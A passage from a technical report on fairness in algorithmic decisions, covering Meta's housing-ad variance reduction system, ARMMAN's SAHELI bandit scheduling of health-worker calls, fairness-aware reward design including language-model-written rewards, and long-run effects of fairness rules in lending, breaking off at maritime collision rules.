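Housing advertisers could not divide the budget this way themselves, because Meta's *Special Ad Categories* (May 2026 version) bars them from selecting by sex, narrowing the age range, choosing postcodes or using lookalike audiences. Meta would have to do it for them, using the estimates of race it already uses. This would openly assign money to racial groups, whereas the VRS does something similar through predicted scores. The open version is easier to audit and probably easier to challenge in court as disparate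 treatment. The paper presents it as proof that better designs are possible, not as a finished replacement.

### The law after 2025 and the end of court oversight

While the settlement was still in effect, the federal government began moving away from disparate impact, the legal theory behind the case. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The order told agencies to give such enforcement low priority and to review existing court settlements based on the theory. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules for fair lending, proposed removing disparate impact from its credit regulation. In January 2026 the housing department, HUD, proposed deleting its own disparate impact rule and leaving the matter to the courts. The *2026 Fair Housing Trends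 Report* (2026) from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an advocacy group, calls 2025 a year of "institutional adoption and deregulation" for AI in housing.

If these rules are removed, tenants, advocacy groups and states could still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act because of the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, though without HUD's rule they would have less guidance on how to prove them. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows such claims, so a lender could more plausibly argue that it no longer has a duty to avoid disparate impact. State laws may still impose one. A company designing a reward around either rule should check its current text, since an agency can change, finalise or abandon a proposal.

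None of this automatically ended Meta's obligations, which came from a court judgment due to run until 27 June 2026. The Clearinghouse's copy of the court record, updated in November 2025, shows no filing after January 2023, so as of that update the government had apparently not asked the court to end the settlement early. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, the last of them revised in December 2024.

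Meta's limits on what advertisers can select seem to have outlasted the oversight. On 29 July 2026, Meta's *Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26* (2026) still set separate audience rules for housing, employment and financial campaigns. The bid adjustments are harder to trace. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a log for software developers that runs to 5 November, has no entry on the VRS, but Meta could weaken or switch off an internal multiplier without affecting anything developers use. Meta may have kept the multiplier to avoid new lawsuits or dropped it because it raised advertisers' costs, but these documents support neither conclusion.

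Researchers could find out by repeating the paired ads. They would first have to rebuild their audiences, because on 22 June 2026, five days before the oversight was due to end, Meta replaced the regional breakdown that Imana and colleagues had used to infer race. Meta describes this in its log as a change of data supplier, from Nielsen to Comscore, and researchers could presumably use the new regions to infer race too. Repeating the original 36 pairs would cost about $1,440 in advertising.

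## Health-worker calls in India: who receives scarce help

The Indian charity ARMMAN has to choose whom to help first. Its mMitra programme sends pregnant women and new mothers a recorded health message every week, from pregnancy until the child is one. About 90% of these women live below the World Bank's poverty line. *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 22% drop out within three months.

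A phone call from a health worker can get a mother to start listening to the programme's messages again. Of 134 mothers who remembered such a call a year later, half said that learning more about the programme had led them to listen more regularly. For others, the worker had corrected the delivery date or moved the messages to a better time of day. About 22% said the call had not really helped. Some 20,000 mothers enrolled each month, but workers could make only 1,000 calls a week, enough to phone roughly one in five mothers once. From April 2022, a software system called SAHELI ("female friend" in Hindi), built with researchers at Google, chose which mothers they phoned.

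### How SAHELI ranks mothers

SAHELI treats the problem as a restless multi-armed bandit. In a multi-armed bandit, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among several options, called "arms" after the levers of slot machines. Here each mother is an arm. The bandit is "restless" because mothers start and stop listening even when no health worker calls them.

Each week, a mother is in one of two states, listening if she stayed on at least one message for more than 30 seconds and not listening otherwise. Her chance of listening the next week depends on her current state and whether she receives a call, so four probabilities describe her behaviour. The reward is 1 for each mother who is listening and 0 for each who is not. The planner tries to maximise the discounted total reward without exceeding a fixed number of calls a week. The reward has no term for income, medical risk or how little help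 a mother has had.

Finding the best plan exactly is impractical for thousands of mothers, so SAHELI uses a shortcut that Peter Whittle published in 1988. The method adds a hypothetical reward, called a subsidy, for each week a mother is not called. Her Whittle index is the smallest subsidy that makes not calling her as good as calling her. Each week, the workers phone the mothers with the highest indices.

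SAHELI estimates the probabilities from past records and then calculates whom to call. It does not learn by trying out calls while it runs, so it is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. Few mothers have received more than one call, so the researchers pool the records of mothers who behave alike. The 2022 version had 20 such clusters and assigned each new mother to one using details she gave at registration, such as her age, education, family income and number of children.

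These estimates are rough, with a mean error of 0.40 in the probabilities of listening without a call. A mother's priority therefore depends heavily on how other women with similar details behaved.

### Two mothers and one call

Suppose two mothers, Asha and Bina, have both stopped listening, and a worker has time to call one of them. The numbers are invented, and a call makes no difference to a mother who is already listening:

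| | Asha | Bina |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening next week without a call | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of listening next week after a call | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that she keeps listening once she has started | 55% | 70% |
| Share of weeks she listens if nobody ever calls | 10% | 40% |

In this simple case, the Whittle index is

> discount factor × extra chance of listening after a call × value of being a listener

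Each mother is 50 percentage points more likely to listen next week if she is listening now than if she is not. With a discount factor of 0.9, listening now is therefore worth 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …, or about 1.82 weeks of listening. Asha's index is 0.9 × 0.05 × 1.82 = 0.08, and Bina's is 0.9 × 0.40 × 1.82 = 0.65.

The worker calls Bina, although Asha is much worse off. Asha ranks low only because a call changes her behaviour so little. A third mother with an 80% chance of resuming without help and 85% after a call would also rank far below Bina. If nothing changes, Asha may never get a call, since there will usually be someone like Bina on the list.

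### The 2021 trial and five years of use

Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested the method on 23,003 mothers for seven weeks. They randomly divided the mothers into three groups of almost equal size. One group received no calls initiated by the charity. In the other two, workers made about 225 calls a week, following the order of enrolment in one group and choosing the mothers with the highest indices in the other.

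The researchers counted how far the number of listeners fell below its starting level each week, then summed these shortfalls. Without calls, the total was 1,944. Calling in order of enrolment reduced it by 101, or 5.2%, which could easily be chance. The bandit reduced it by 622, or 32.0% (p = 0.044). That is roughly 0.4 extra weeks of listening per call, compared with 0.06 for calls in order of enrolment. The difference between the two calling methods was less certain (p = 0.098).

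In the first week, every mother the bandit selected had stopped listening, compared with 64% of those called in order of enrolment. In this sense it did direct help to people who needed it, but it chose them from only four of the trial's 40 clusters, those where calls seemed most likely to work. About 48% of the mothers in the trial had, like Asha, less than a 20% chance of resuming in any week without help, and those in clusters where calls seemed less likely to work could wait indefinitely for one.

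*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews the whole project, from spring 2020 to summer 2025. It reports that SAHELI benefited more than 350,000 mothers, well short of the million forecast in the 2022 paper for the end of 2023. Phoning 350,000 people at 1,000 calls a week would take almost seven years, so the figure presumably includes many mothers whom the system ranked but never selected.

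The review also describes a switch to decision-focused learning, which adjusts the system's predicted probabilities to maximise the listening that the resulting calls would have produced, as estimated from past records. Ordinary training makes the predictions as accurate as possible, but an error matters only if it changes who gets a call. For example, if the program estimates Asha's chance after a call at 15% instead of 10%, Bina still comes first.

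In a six-week trial with three groups of 3,000 mothers, decision-focused learning reduced the shortfall in listeners by 31%, and ordinary training reduced it by 10%. ARMMAN later adopted the new method. A similar approach to ordinary training achieved a much larger reduction of 32% in 2021, so the improvement depends on the model and the mothers involved.

### From listening to health

Listening is only a means to better health, so a system could raise its reward without helping anyone. In *Beyond Listenership* (2025), Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues looked for effects on what mothers knew and did. Their trial enrolled 34,453 mothers in three cohorts, and workers made the calls between February and April 2024. The researchers also ran the selection program on the control group, without calling anyone in it, to find mothers it would have chosen. Interviewers who did not know which group a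 mother was in later put 23 questions to these mothers and to those chosen for calls.

Three answers stood out in the first two cohorts:

| Answer | Control | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Scored as correct on baby's birth weight | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

The gains in calcium and iron would matter, because few of these mothers kept taking either after giving birth. But with 23 questions, one or two results like these could appear by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.002, and none of the three results meets that threshold. The third cohort, which included more than a third of the mothers, showed no significant difference. The researchers attribute this to its higher listening rate, which left less room for improvement.

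The birth-weight result is also hard to interpret. About 99% of mothers in both groups said they knew their baby's weight, but only answers of 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more counted as correct. A mother who accurately reported a lower weight apparently got no credit, so the question may have measured the babies' weights as much as the mothers' knowledge.

The groups also differed because the researchers surveyed only those selected mothers who had answered the health worker's call (3,469 of 4,495), but could not identify which mothers in the control group would have answered. They compared mothers with similar Whittle indices, and everyone surveyed in both groups had answered the survey call, but the called group may still have contained more people who were easy to reach and already looking after their health. The evidence that calls change health behaviour is promising but still weak.

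### Who got the calls

ARMMAN wanted SAHELI to favour mothers with less money and education. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding impact of mobile health programs*, checked this after the system had been running:

| | Enrolled mothers | Mothers selected for calls |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no schooling | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Family income of 5,000–10,000 rupees a month | About 30% | Almost 40% |

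A mother with little or no schooling was therefore about twice as likely as the average mother to be on the call list. Mothers who had listened least also benefited disproportionately. Over three months, 5,000 mothers in the SAHELI group gained an average of 12 seconds of listening compared with a similar group that received no calls. The quarter of mothers who had listened least beforehand gained an average of 39 seconds. These gains are small, but the averages include mothers who never got a call.

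This result arose because calls seemed to work well for these mothers in the records the system learned from, not because the reward required it. If later records showed that poorer mothers responded less, perhaps because they shared a phone, the system would move calls away from them under the same reward. The 2022 paper by Verma and colleagues did not build priority for particular groups into the objective, leaving that to future work. ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion, so nobody could check whether calls were fair by either measure.

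The rules applied before the ranking also affect who gets help. The deployed system excluded anyone who had not listened to a message for six weeks, because many of those numbers were wrong or out of service. In the 2024 trial, a similar filter reduced the pool from 34,453 mothers to 19,970. Such filters avoid wasted calls, but they could also exclude a mother who has lost access to her phone and needs help most. Verma, Singh and colleagues point out in *SAHELI for Mobile Health Programs in Maternal and Child Care* that a mother who is not selected still gets the recorded messages and can ask for a call herself.

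A minimum gap between calls to the same mother also spreads the calls more widely. After early tests, the researchers increased this gap from three weeks to 12. They did this for efficiency, since a first call got 30% of silent mothers listening again but a repeat call three weeks later worked for only 20%. The longer gap also stops the program from repeatedly calling the most responsive mothers.

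### Balancing outcomes between groups

A more deliberate approach is to replace the total with a welfare function. Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, first divide the weekly calls between groups, then use the Whittle index within each group. If V is the total reward a group can expect from its share of the calls, the two objectives are

> max-min: maximise the lowest value of V ÷ group size

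> product: maximise V₁ × V₂ × V₃ …

In their small numerical example, as at the constructed depot, the product method loses less of the total than max-min. Max-min assigns each call in turn to the group with the lowest average outcome. The product method gives each call to the group whose outcome it would raise by the largest percentage. This favours small groups, because one extra listener is a 10% gain for a group with ten listeners and a 1% gain for a group with a hundred. Killian and colleagues correct for this by adding copies of the smaller groups' members until all groups are the same size, dividing the calls, and scaling the shares back to the real sizes.

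They tested the methods only in simulation. In a model of a maternal health programme, both methods made outcomes two to four times more equal between groups, by the Gini index, and reduced total listening by at most 15%. The groups differed in how strongly they responded to calls, not in income or education. The model also allowed calls to 30% of mothers each round (60 of 200), whereas workers in the 2021 trial could call only about 3% of a group each week. With so few calls, the loss in total listening could be quite different.

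In another simulation, two of the five groups gained almost nothing from intervention. When more calls were available, max-min gave them to those two groups because they were still the worst off. The corrected product method gave calls to the three groups that could benefit and balanced the outcomes among them.

Max-min and the product can both disagree sharply with SAHELI's reward. If workers could call either Asha or Bina, but not both, whenever she stopped listening, the calls would raise the share of weeks Asha listens from 10% to 18%, or Bina's share from 40% to 67%. Both rules favour Asha, even though calling Bina adds more than three times as many weeks of listening.

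### A guaranteed chance of a call

Another possibility is to promise everyone at least some chance of a call. Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, observe that Whittle-based systems tend to concentrate their help on a few people and ignore most of the others. Their method, ProbFair, gives person *i* a fixed probability pᵢ of receiving help in each round. It chooses these probabilities to

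> maximise Σ fᵢ(pᵢ), subject to ℓ ≤ pᵢ ≤ u and Σ pᵢ = k

Here fᵢ is the long-run share of time person i spends in the good state, ℓ is the guaranteed minimum, u is a maximum, and k is the number of calls available. A lottery then selects exactly k people each round according to their probabilities.

The researchers simulated 100 people over 180 rounds, with enough resources to help 20 in each round. The table gives the share of the benefit that each rule kept, compared with a Whittle policy that had no guarantee:

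| Rule | Minimum times each person can expect help | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Whittle index | 0 | 100% |
| ProbFair, at least 5.6% per round | 10 | 88.7% |
| ProbFair, at least 10% per round | 18 | 80.8% |
| Everyone in turn | 36 | 57.0% |

A simpler rule did slightly better. It used the Whittle index for most choices but kept some places for people who had not yet had their turn in the current period. With the same minimum of 10, it kept 90.8% of the benefit and spread help more evenly than ProbFair. Unlike the simpler rule, ProbFair is mathematically guaranteed to come close to the best policy of its type. In another test, on a model of patients using breathing machines for sleep apnoea, ProbFair kept about 80% of the benefit. Neither test involved ARMMAN, and neither method was deployed.

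An obvious objection to a guarantee is that it directs some calls to people who benefit little from them. Every call to Asha is one that Bina doesn't get. Killian and colleagues make a related criticism using the example of a diabetes programme with too few blood-sugar monitors. Giving every patient an equal chance of receiving a monitor would send some to patients who improve without them, leaving fewer for those who need one.

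Herlihy and colleagues reply that a call can still help one person even if it would help another more. They also argue that it is reasonable to make access fair, because the programme controls who gets help but only partly controls the results. Clinicians report distress when scarcity forces them to refuse a patient, and they may abandon an efficient system for something like taking everyone in turn. In the simulation, that switch would lose 43% of the benefit, compared with 11% for the smaller guarantee.

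The loss can be smaller still when repeated calls to the same person bring diminishing returns. Suppose a worker uses a lottery each week to choose whether to call Asha or Bina. If Bina always gets the call, their combined listening averages 77% of a week, up from 50% with no calls. Giving Asha a 20% chance each week lowers the average to 75%, which preserves 94% of the gain.

A guarantee would also help ARMMAN learn how mothers respond to calls. Mate and colleagues found that some clusters had no records of what happened after a call, so they filled in the missing probabilities with a rule of thumb. If that guess is too low, the system will never collect the data to correct it, just as a bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Assigning half of the 1,000 weekly calls by lottery would give each new mother about an 11% chance of a call and provide the missing evidence,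 though a smaller lottery might be enough. If calls do fail for some mothers, more calls won't help them much, and the charity would do better to find out what would.

### Rewards written from plain-language goals

A charity's priorities can change faster than its software. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets staff state a goal in ordinary language, such as giving priority to low-income mothers. A language model writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a policy on each one in simulation and reports how listening would be distributed by age, income and education. The language model then picks the reward function that best matches the request and bases its next round of proposals on it.

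The wording of a request can leave a lot undecided. "Prioritise low-income mothers and older mothers" could become either of these rewards, where each description equals 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not:

> listening × low income × older

> listening × (low income + older)

The first formula gives a reward only when a mother who listens is both poor and older. The second gives 1 for a mother with either characteristic and 2 for a mother with both. Under both formulas, a mother with neither characteristic adds no reward by listening, so the planner has no reason to call her. Adding 1 inside the brackets of the second formula would keep her in consideration while still giving the others priority.

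Behari and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on anonymised ARMMAN records and describe the results as near human level. But *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that a slightly modified version sometimes gave almost all the benefit to one of the two groups in a request, and that it also chose rewards when another candidate was better for both groups. In one case, a request to prioritise low-income mothers reduced listening among highly educated mothers, which the user had not asked for and might not have noticed. Today's language models are much more capable and might make fewer such mistakes, but they would still have to choose how to balance the two groups.

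*Balancing Act* therefore takes the final choice away from the language model. In its Social Choice Language Model, the language model still writes the candidates, but a separate program scores each one on every goal. The scores, sᵢ, go into a formula whose setting, *p*, the user chooses:

> overall score = (average of sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

At *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it ranks candidates by the product of their scores, and at minus infinity it ranks them by their lowest score alone. Suppose one candidate scores 40 for low-income mothers and 5 for older ones, while another scores 20 and 18. The first ranks higher by the average, and the second ranks higher by the product or the minimum. A third candidate with 15 and 14 never ranks first at any *p*, because the second scores higher on both goals.

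In simulations, when requests had several goals, this method chose rewards that matched them significantly better than the earlier method did. Neither paper reports using its method to schedule real calls. The newer method can also treat "do not shift listening between education levels" as a separate goal, which would help prevent the side effect described above. It can do this only for characteristics the charity records, so it could not protect mothers of a particular caste or religion.

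## Lending: a rule met today and its effect years later

A loan to someone who can't repay it can leave that person worse off than a refusal. The default lowers the borrower's credit score, which counts against their next application. A lender's decisions therefore affect its future applicants, and a rule that equalises lending this year can widen the gap between groups in later years.

### When a loan helps the borrower

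Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when this happens. Their model covers one round of lending and involves no reinforcement learning. In their main simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points of credit score, a borrower who defaults loses 150, and a refused applicant's score stays the same. For someone who repays with probability *p*, a loan changes the score on average by

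> 75 × p − 150 × (1 − p) = 225 × p − 150

This is positive only if *p* is above 2/3. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan breaks even at *p* = 0.8. Loans with *p* between 2/3 and 0.8 help borrowers on average but lose the bank money, so a fairness rule does good when it makes the bank grant them. Below 2/3, each further loan lowers the group's average score.

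Take an invented group of 100 people, in which 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the most reliable first. Its profit is in units of what it gains on one repaid loan:

| Share of group given loans | Change in group's average score | Bank's profit on the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | +10 |
| 40% | +14.25 | +5 |
| 60% | +6.75 | −25 |
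| 80% | −0.75 | −55 |

A bank free to maximise profit would lend to only 20% of the disadvantaged group. A parity rule requires the bank to lend to the same share of both groups but lets it choose that share. Suppose that 80% of the other group has a 90% chance of repaying and the rest a 50% chance. If the disadvantaged group makes up less than a quarter of applicants, the most profitable equal share is 80%, and the group's average score falls. If it makes up between a quarter and two-thirds, the most profitable equal share is 40%, which is also the best share in the table for the group. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that parity is most likely to cause harm when the disadvantaged group is small.

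They also tested the rules on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. Equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black applicants when a default cost the bank four times what it gained from a repaid loan, but not when a default cost ten times that gain. In the second case, the bank is more cautious and presumably lends to fewer White applicants, so the rate it must match for Black applicants is lower. Equal opportunity, which requires equal lending rates among people who would repay, did not lower the average in either case. In other populations it can lower the average, and it can even lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit.

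Two changes to the assumptions favour parity. First, the bank may underestimate how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. If the 60 people it rates at 50% actually repay 75% of the time, the loans in the last two rows of the table help them. Second, a refusal may harm the applicant. If it lowers their score by 50 points, a loan is better than a refusal for anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying, and lending to 80% of the disadvantaged group leaves it better off than lending to 40%.

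### Equal every year, unequal overall

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google simulated this kind of lending over many rounds. Srinivasan (2020) describes their simulator and two of their findings in *ML-fairness-gym*. An equal opportunity rule sometimes led the bank to lend too freely to the disadvantaged group, whose credit scores then fell further behind than they did when the bank maximised profit. But the group also received significantly more loans. Whether the rule helped therefore depends on whether credit scores or access to loans is the better measure of welfare.

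The other finding was that meeting the rule at every step did not meet it over the whole simulation. These invented figures show how many creditworthy applicants got loans:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 270 of 300 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Both years | 320 of 400 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

The lender treated the groups equally in each year, but most of Group 2's creditworthy members applied in the year when loans were scarce.

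### Putting the long run into the learner

*Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) models lending as a constrained Markov decision process. The state includes two numbers for each applicant, one for good credit history and one for bad, and the estimated chance of repayment is the good number divided by their sum. Repaying adds 1 to the good number, and defaulting adds 1 to the bad one. A refusal can also add to the bad number, because a refused applicant may turn to more expensive loans. An applicant with a good number of 8 and a bad number of 2 starts with an estimated 80% chance of repayment. Repaying raises this to 82%, defaulting lowers it to 73%, and a refusal that adds 0.5 to the bad number lowers it to 76%.

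The reward is the bank's expected profit minus a charge for risk. The constraint is

> |long-run loan rate of the majority − long-run loan rate of the minority| ≤ 0.1

where each rate averages over all future decisions, with later ones counting for less. The researchers fitted part of the simulation to US credit scores and compared four policies:

| Policy | Bank's reward | Long-run gap |
|---|---|---|
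| No constraint | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Constraint that assumes applicants never change | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Constraint on the long run | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

The long-run constraint reduced the bank's reward by only 0.3%, but most of the improvement came from having any constraint. Predicting how applicants change reduced the gap from 0.14 to 0.10, but under an equal opportunity rule it reduced the gap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Wen and colleagues chose several settings by hand, including the harm from a refusal, so prediction could matter more or less for a real lender.

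A lender that does not know how applicants change would have to learn this while still lending fairly. Wen and colleagues suggest starting with the last policy in the table, which is fair however people change, and switching once there is enough data. With 20 possible states and ten decisions per applicant, their guarantee requires more than eight trillion applicants before the switch, even under favourable assumptions. This is a worst-case bound, and a real lender might need far fewer, but the proof would not cover an earlier switch.

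Xu, Deng and colleagues address the problem in the two-year example with a method called Equal Long-term Benefit Rate (ELBERT). As *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) sets out, each group has a supply and a demand at every step. For parity, these are loans and applicants. For equal opportunity, they are loans to people who would repay and the number of people who would repay. ELBERT adds up each before dividing:

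> long-term benefit rate = group's total supply ÷ group's total demand

The rates in the example are therefore 80% and 60%, and the learner maximises

> total reward − α × (difference between the rates)²

A ratio of totals does not break down into a reward for each step, but calculus gives a usable approximation. If 240 of Group 2's 400 creditworthy applicants have received loans, one more loan to a creditworthy applicant raises the group's rate by 1/400, or 0.25 percentage points. Refusing one more creditworthy applicant lowers it by about 240/400², or 0.15 points. The learner can use these effects as step rewards and recalculate them as its policy changes. In simulators of lending, epidemic control and incident monitoring, the method reduced the gap while keeping the reward high.

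Each group's rate counts only people who apply, so it can rise because people stop applying. If 100 of Group 2's 160 refused applicants had given up before applying, its rate would be 240 of 300, or 80%, and the gap would disappear without any extra loans. Applicants may well behave this way. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates a loan market in which people can opt out, and finds that a static test misses trade-offs between accuracy, fairness and keeping applicants. A lender using ELBERT should therefore report the number of applicants as well as the rates.

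Advantage regularisation, which Eric Yu and colleagues proposed in 2022, works on the training signal. An action's advantage is how much better it is expected to turn out than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. In simplified form, when the gap between groups exceeds a tolerance, the method uses

> adjusted advantage = advantage − β₁ × (gap − tolerance) − β₂ × (increase in the gap)

Suppose the tolerance is 5 points, both weights are 0.1, and a refusal with an advantage of 0.5 widens the gap from 12 points to 13. The adjusted advantage is 0.5 − 0.7 − 0.1 = −0.3, so training makes such refusals less likely. In simulations of lending, vaccination and incident monitoring, the learned policies often earned more and violated the fairness requirement less than earlier rules.

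Zhun Deng and colleagues took a different approach in 2023, requiring group fairness at every step:

> |loan rate of group 1 at step t − loan rate of group 2 at step t| ≤ ε, for every t

A learner can provably approach the best policy of this kind while keeping violations small, if the problem has a limited number of states. The learner still plans ahead for the bank's reward, but narrowing a gap later does not count toward meeting the constraint.

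### The price now and the price later

A fairness constraint can cause a large loss at first but only a small one in the long run. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) require the gap between two groups' average scores to stay within a limit. They prove that the price of fairness in a single round can approach 100%, even if the groups start out almost identical.

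Keeping a credit score gap from widening can cost a bank much of its profit. Suppose two groups of equal size have repayment chances of 90% and 79%. On average, the bank gains 0.5 on each loan to the first group and loses 0.05 on each loan to the second. Under the score changes from Liu and colleagues, a loan raises scores by an average of 52.5 points in the first group and 27.75 in the second, so the gap grows even if everyone gets a loan. To stop it growing this round, the bank must refuse nearly half of the first group even if it lends to everyone in the second, and it gives up 57% of the profit it would make by lending only to the first group.

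With more rounds, the bank can wait for the second group to catch up. Jabbari and Wang's "investment" policy lends to people whose scores are likely to rise, even if the bank loses money on them at first. Because scores have a maximum, nearly all these borrowers eventually reach it, and the early losses become negligible compared with the later profits. The proof needs strong assumptions. One version assumes that borrowers rarely default and that each repayment cuts the chance of a default by at least two-thirds. The policy never lends to people who would probably lose from a loan, so the permitted gap has to be wide enough to allow for them.

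In a simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, the investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than a policy that maximised each round's profit. But the listed settings suggest a different explanation from the one in the proof. A repaid loan earns the bank 2 and a default costs it 2, while the borrower's score rises by 2 or falls by 14. On average, the bank therefore profits when the chance of repayment is above 50%, but the borrower benefits only when it is above 87.5%. The paper assumes the opposite, that the bank has the stricter threshold. With these settings, the investment policy would do well by withholding profitable loans that harm borrowers, and no unprofitable loan would be worth making as an investment.

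Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, find that a fairer policy can pay off after a single change in scores. In their main simulations, a default costs the bank five times what a repaid loan earns, so the bank breaks even when the chance of repayment is about 83%. Suppose a borrower at the break-even point repays, and the chance of repaying again rises to 90%. The next loan then earns, on average, 0.9 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.4 of the profit on a repaid loan. If the borrower defaults instead, the bank can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. Lending slightly below the break-even point can therefore pay for itself if the borrower comes back. The model does not include competitors, who could win the improved customer.

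The researchers tested this on the US credit scores with the usual changes of +75 and −150, plus a loss of 50 for a refusal. With a max-min rule, the best choices began at a cut-off of about 580 for Black applicants, compared with 655 for a bank that ignored fairness. For any smaller weight on fairness, some fairer policy was at least as good for both the bank and the worse-off group, and better for one of them. But when the objective penalised the gap between groups, the bank also refused more White applicants, and the bank's later losses were lowest with no weight on fairness.

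The choice of base metric can also hide harm. In another test, repaying left scores unchanged and defaulting lowered them. When the bank was judged by the accuracy of its decisions, it appeared to benefit from lending more to Black applicants, because those who defaulted became less creditworthy and therefore easier to reject correctly. There was no such improvement when the bank was judged by profit.

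### Rules a court can check and outcomes it has to predict

The large practical advantage of a constraint at every step is that a court can check it by counting applications and loans, without any theory of how borrowers change. But a lender can pass every check while the totals stay unequal or the disadvantaged group's scores fall.

A constraint on the long-run outcome targets what people ultimately care about, but which lending policy it favors depends on the model. In the invented group of 100, lending to 80% is worse than lending to 40% if refusal is harmless, and better if refusal takes 50 points from an applicant. Loan records alone can't show which assumption is true, and a lender could pick the one that suits it. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* quotes a 2020 study's finding that the same constraint "can have opposite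 impact depending on the underlying problem scenarios". The constraint helped only when the improvement in people's later qualifications after approval outweighed the loss of motivation from easier approval.

The time scale is another difficulty. In the credit data, a defaulter is someone who falls at least 90 days behind on a payment within the following 18 to 24 months. If each round of lending took that long, the 100 rounds in these simulations would last at least 150 years. Liu and colleagues limit their analysis to one round partly because, over longer periods, the wider economy could matter more than the lending rule.

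Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) note that it is often impossible to predict whether a long-run intervention will work, and propose monitoring decisions for bias as they happen. Monitoring seems the most sensible way to combine the two kinds of constraint. A lender could use a long-run model to choose its rule, publish the model's prediction of how the scores of borrowers near the cut-off will change over two years, and keep a simple limit on each year's lending gap. If those scores fell when the model had predicted a rise, the lender would have to change the rule.

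### What credit law asks a lender to show

None of these studies involves a working lender. Several use the same set of old credit scores, and the researchers assumed how much scores change rather than measuring it. Wen and colleagues point out that measuring it would require records of the same people over time. Credit bureaus hold such records even for people a particular bank refused, so a lender could compare the later scores of applicants just above and just below its cut-off.

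US credit law mostly concerns decisions a lender has already made. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from treating applicants differently because of race, sex and certain other traits, and requires them to tell refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal. Lenders do not have to show that a group's credit scores will rise. A lender can therefore comply and still leave a group worse off, and evidence of a long-run benefit would not excuse unequal treatment today.

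This is a serious obstacle for most of the methods above, because they use a different cut-off for each group. Liu and colleagues and Valdrighi and colleagues both acknowledge the legal risk. In Valdrighi and colleagues' simulation, even the bank that ignored fairness used race, with cut-offs of about 655 for Black applicants and 600 for White ones. US rules also generally stop lenders from asking about race except for mortgages, so a lender would often have to estimate it, as Meta does. The law allows written programmes for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2025 proposal to drop disparate impact would also bar for-profit lenders from using race or sex in them. The proposal would also give lenders less reason to examine gaps between groups.

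Liu and colleagues suggest another objective, raising the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible without reducing the bank's profit by more than a set amount. A lender could adapt this without using race by lending to everyone whose chance of repaying is above 2/3. In the invented example, the disadvantaged group would get its best result, an average gain of 14.25 points, and the bank's profit on that group would fall from 10 to 5. The lender could also tell every refused applicant plainly that the reason was a high risk of default. The loan rates would still be 40% and 80%, so the policy would fail a parity test.

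## Ships: collision law written as limits on actions

Collision law at sea applies to every encounter separately, so a captain who gives way nine times out of ten when required to has still broken the law once. The captain can't make up for this later, whereas a lender that exceeds its limit one year can correct the gap the next. A constraint that holds only on average, like the depot's service floor, is therefore unsuitable for collision law.

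The law is the Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS), which dates from 1972. For two engine-powered ships on a collision course, it distinguishes three encounters:

- **Overtaking:** the faster ship, coming from behind, passes clear on either side. The ship ahead keeps its course and speed.
- **Head-on:** both ships turn to starboard, which is to the right.
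- **Crossing:** the ship that has the other on its right turns to starboard. The other keeps its course and speed.

The give-way vessel must move out of the way, and the stand-on vessel must hold its course. If the give-way vessel does too little, the stand-on vessel has to manoeuvre after all.

*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) turns these duties into limits on what a learner may do. Their system is reinforcement learning in the strict sense, though they tested it only in simulation.

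### The crossing rule in temporal logic

Ordinary logic connects statements with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "implies" (⟹). Temporal logic adds operators for time. G means that a statement is true at every future step, and F means that it is true at one future step or more. A subscript limits the operator to a period, written here in square brackets, so F[0,130] means "at some point in the next 130 seconds". With Krasowski and Althoff's numbers filled in, the crossing rule is

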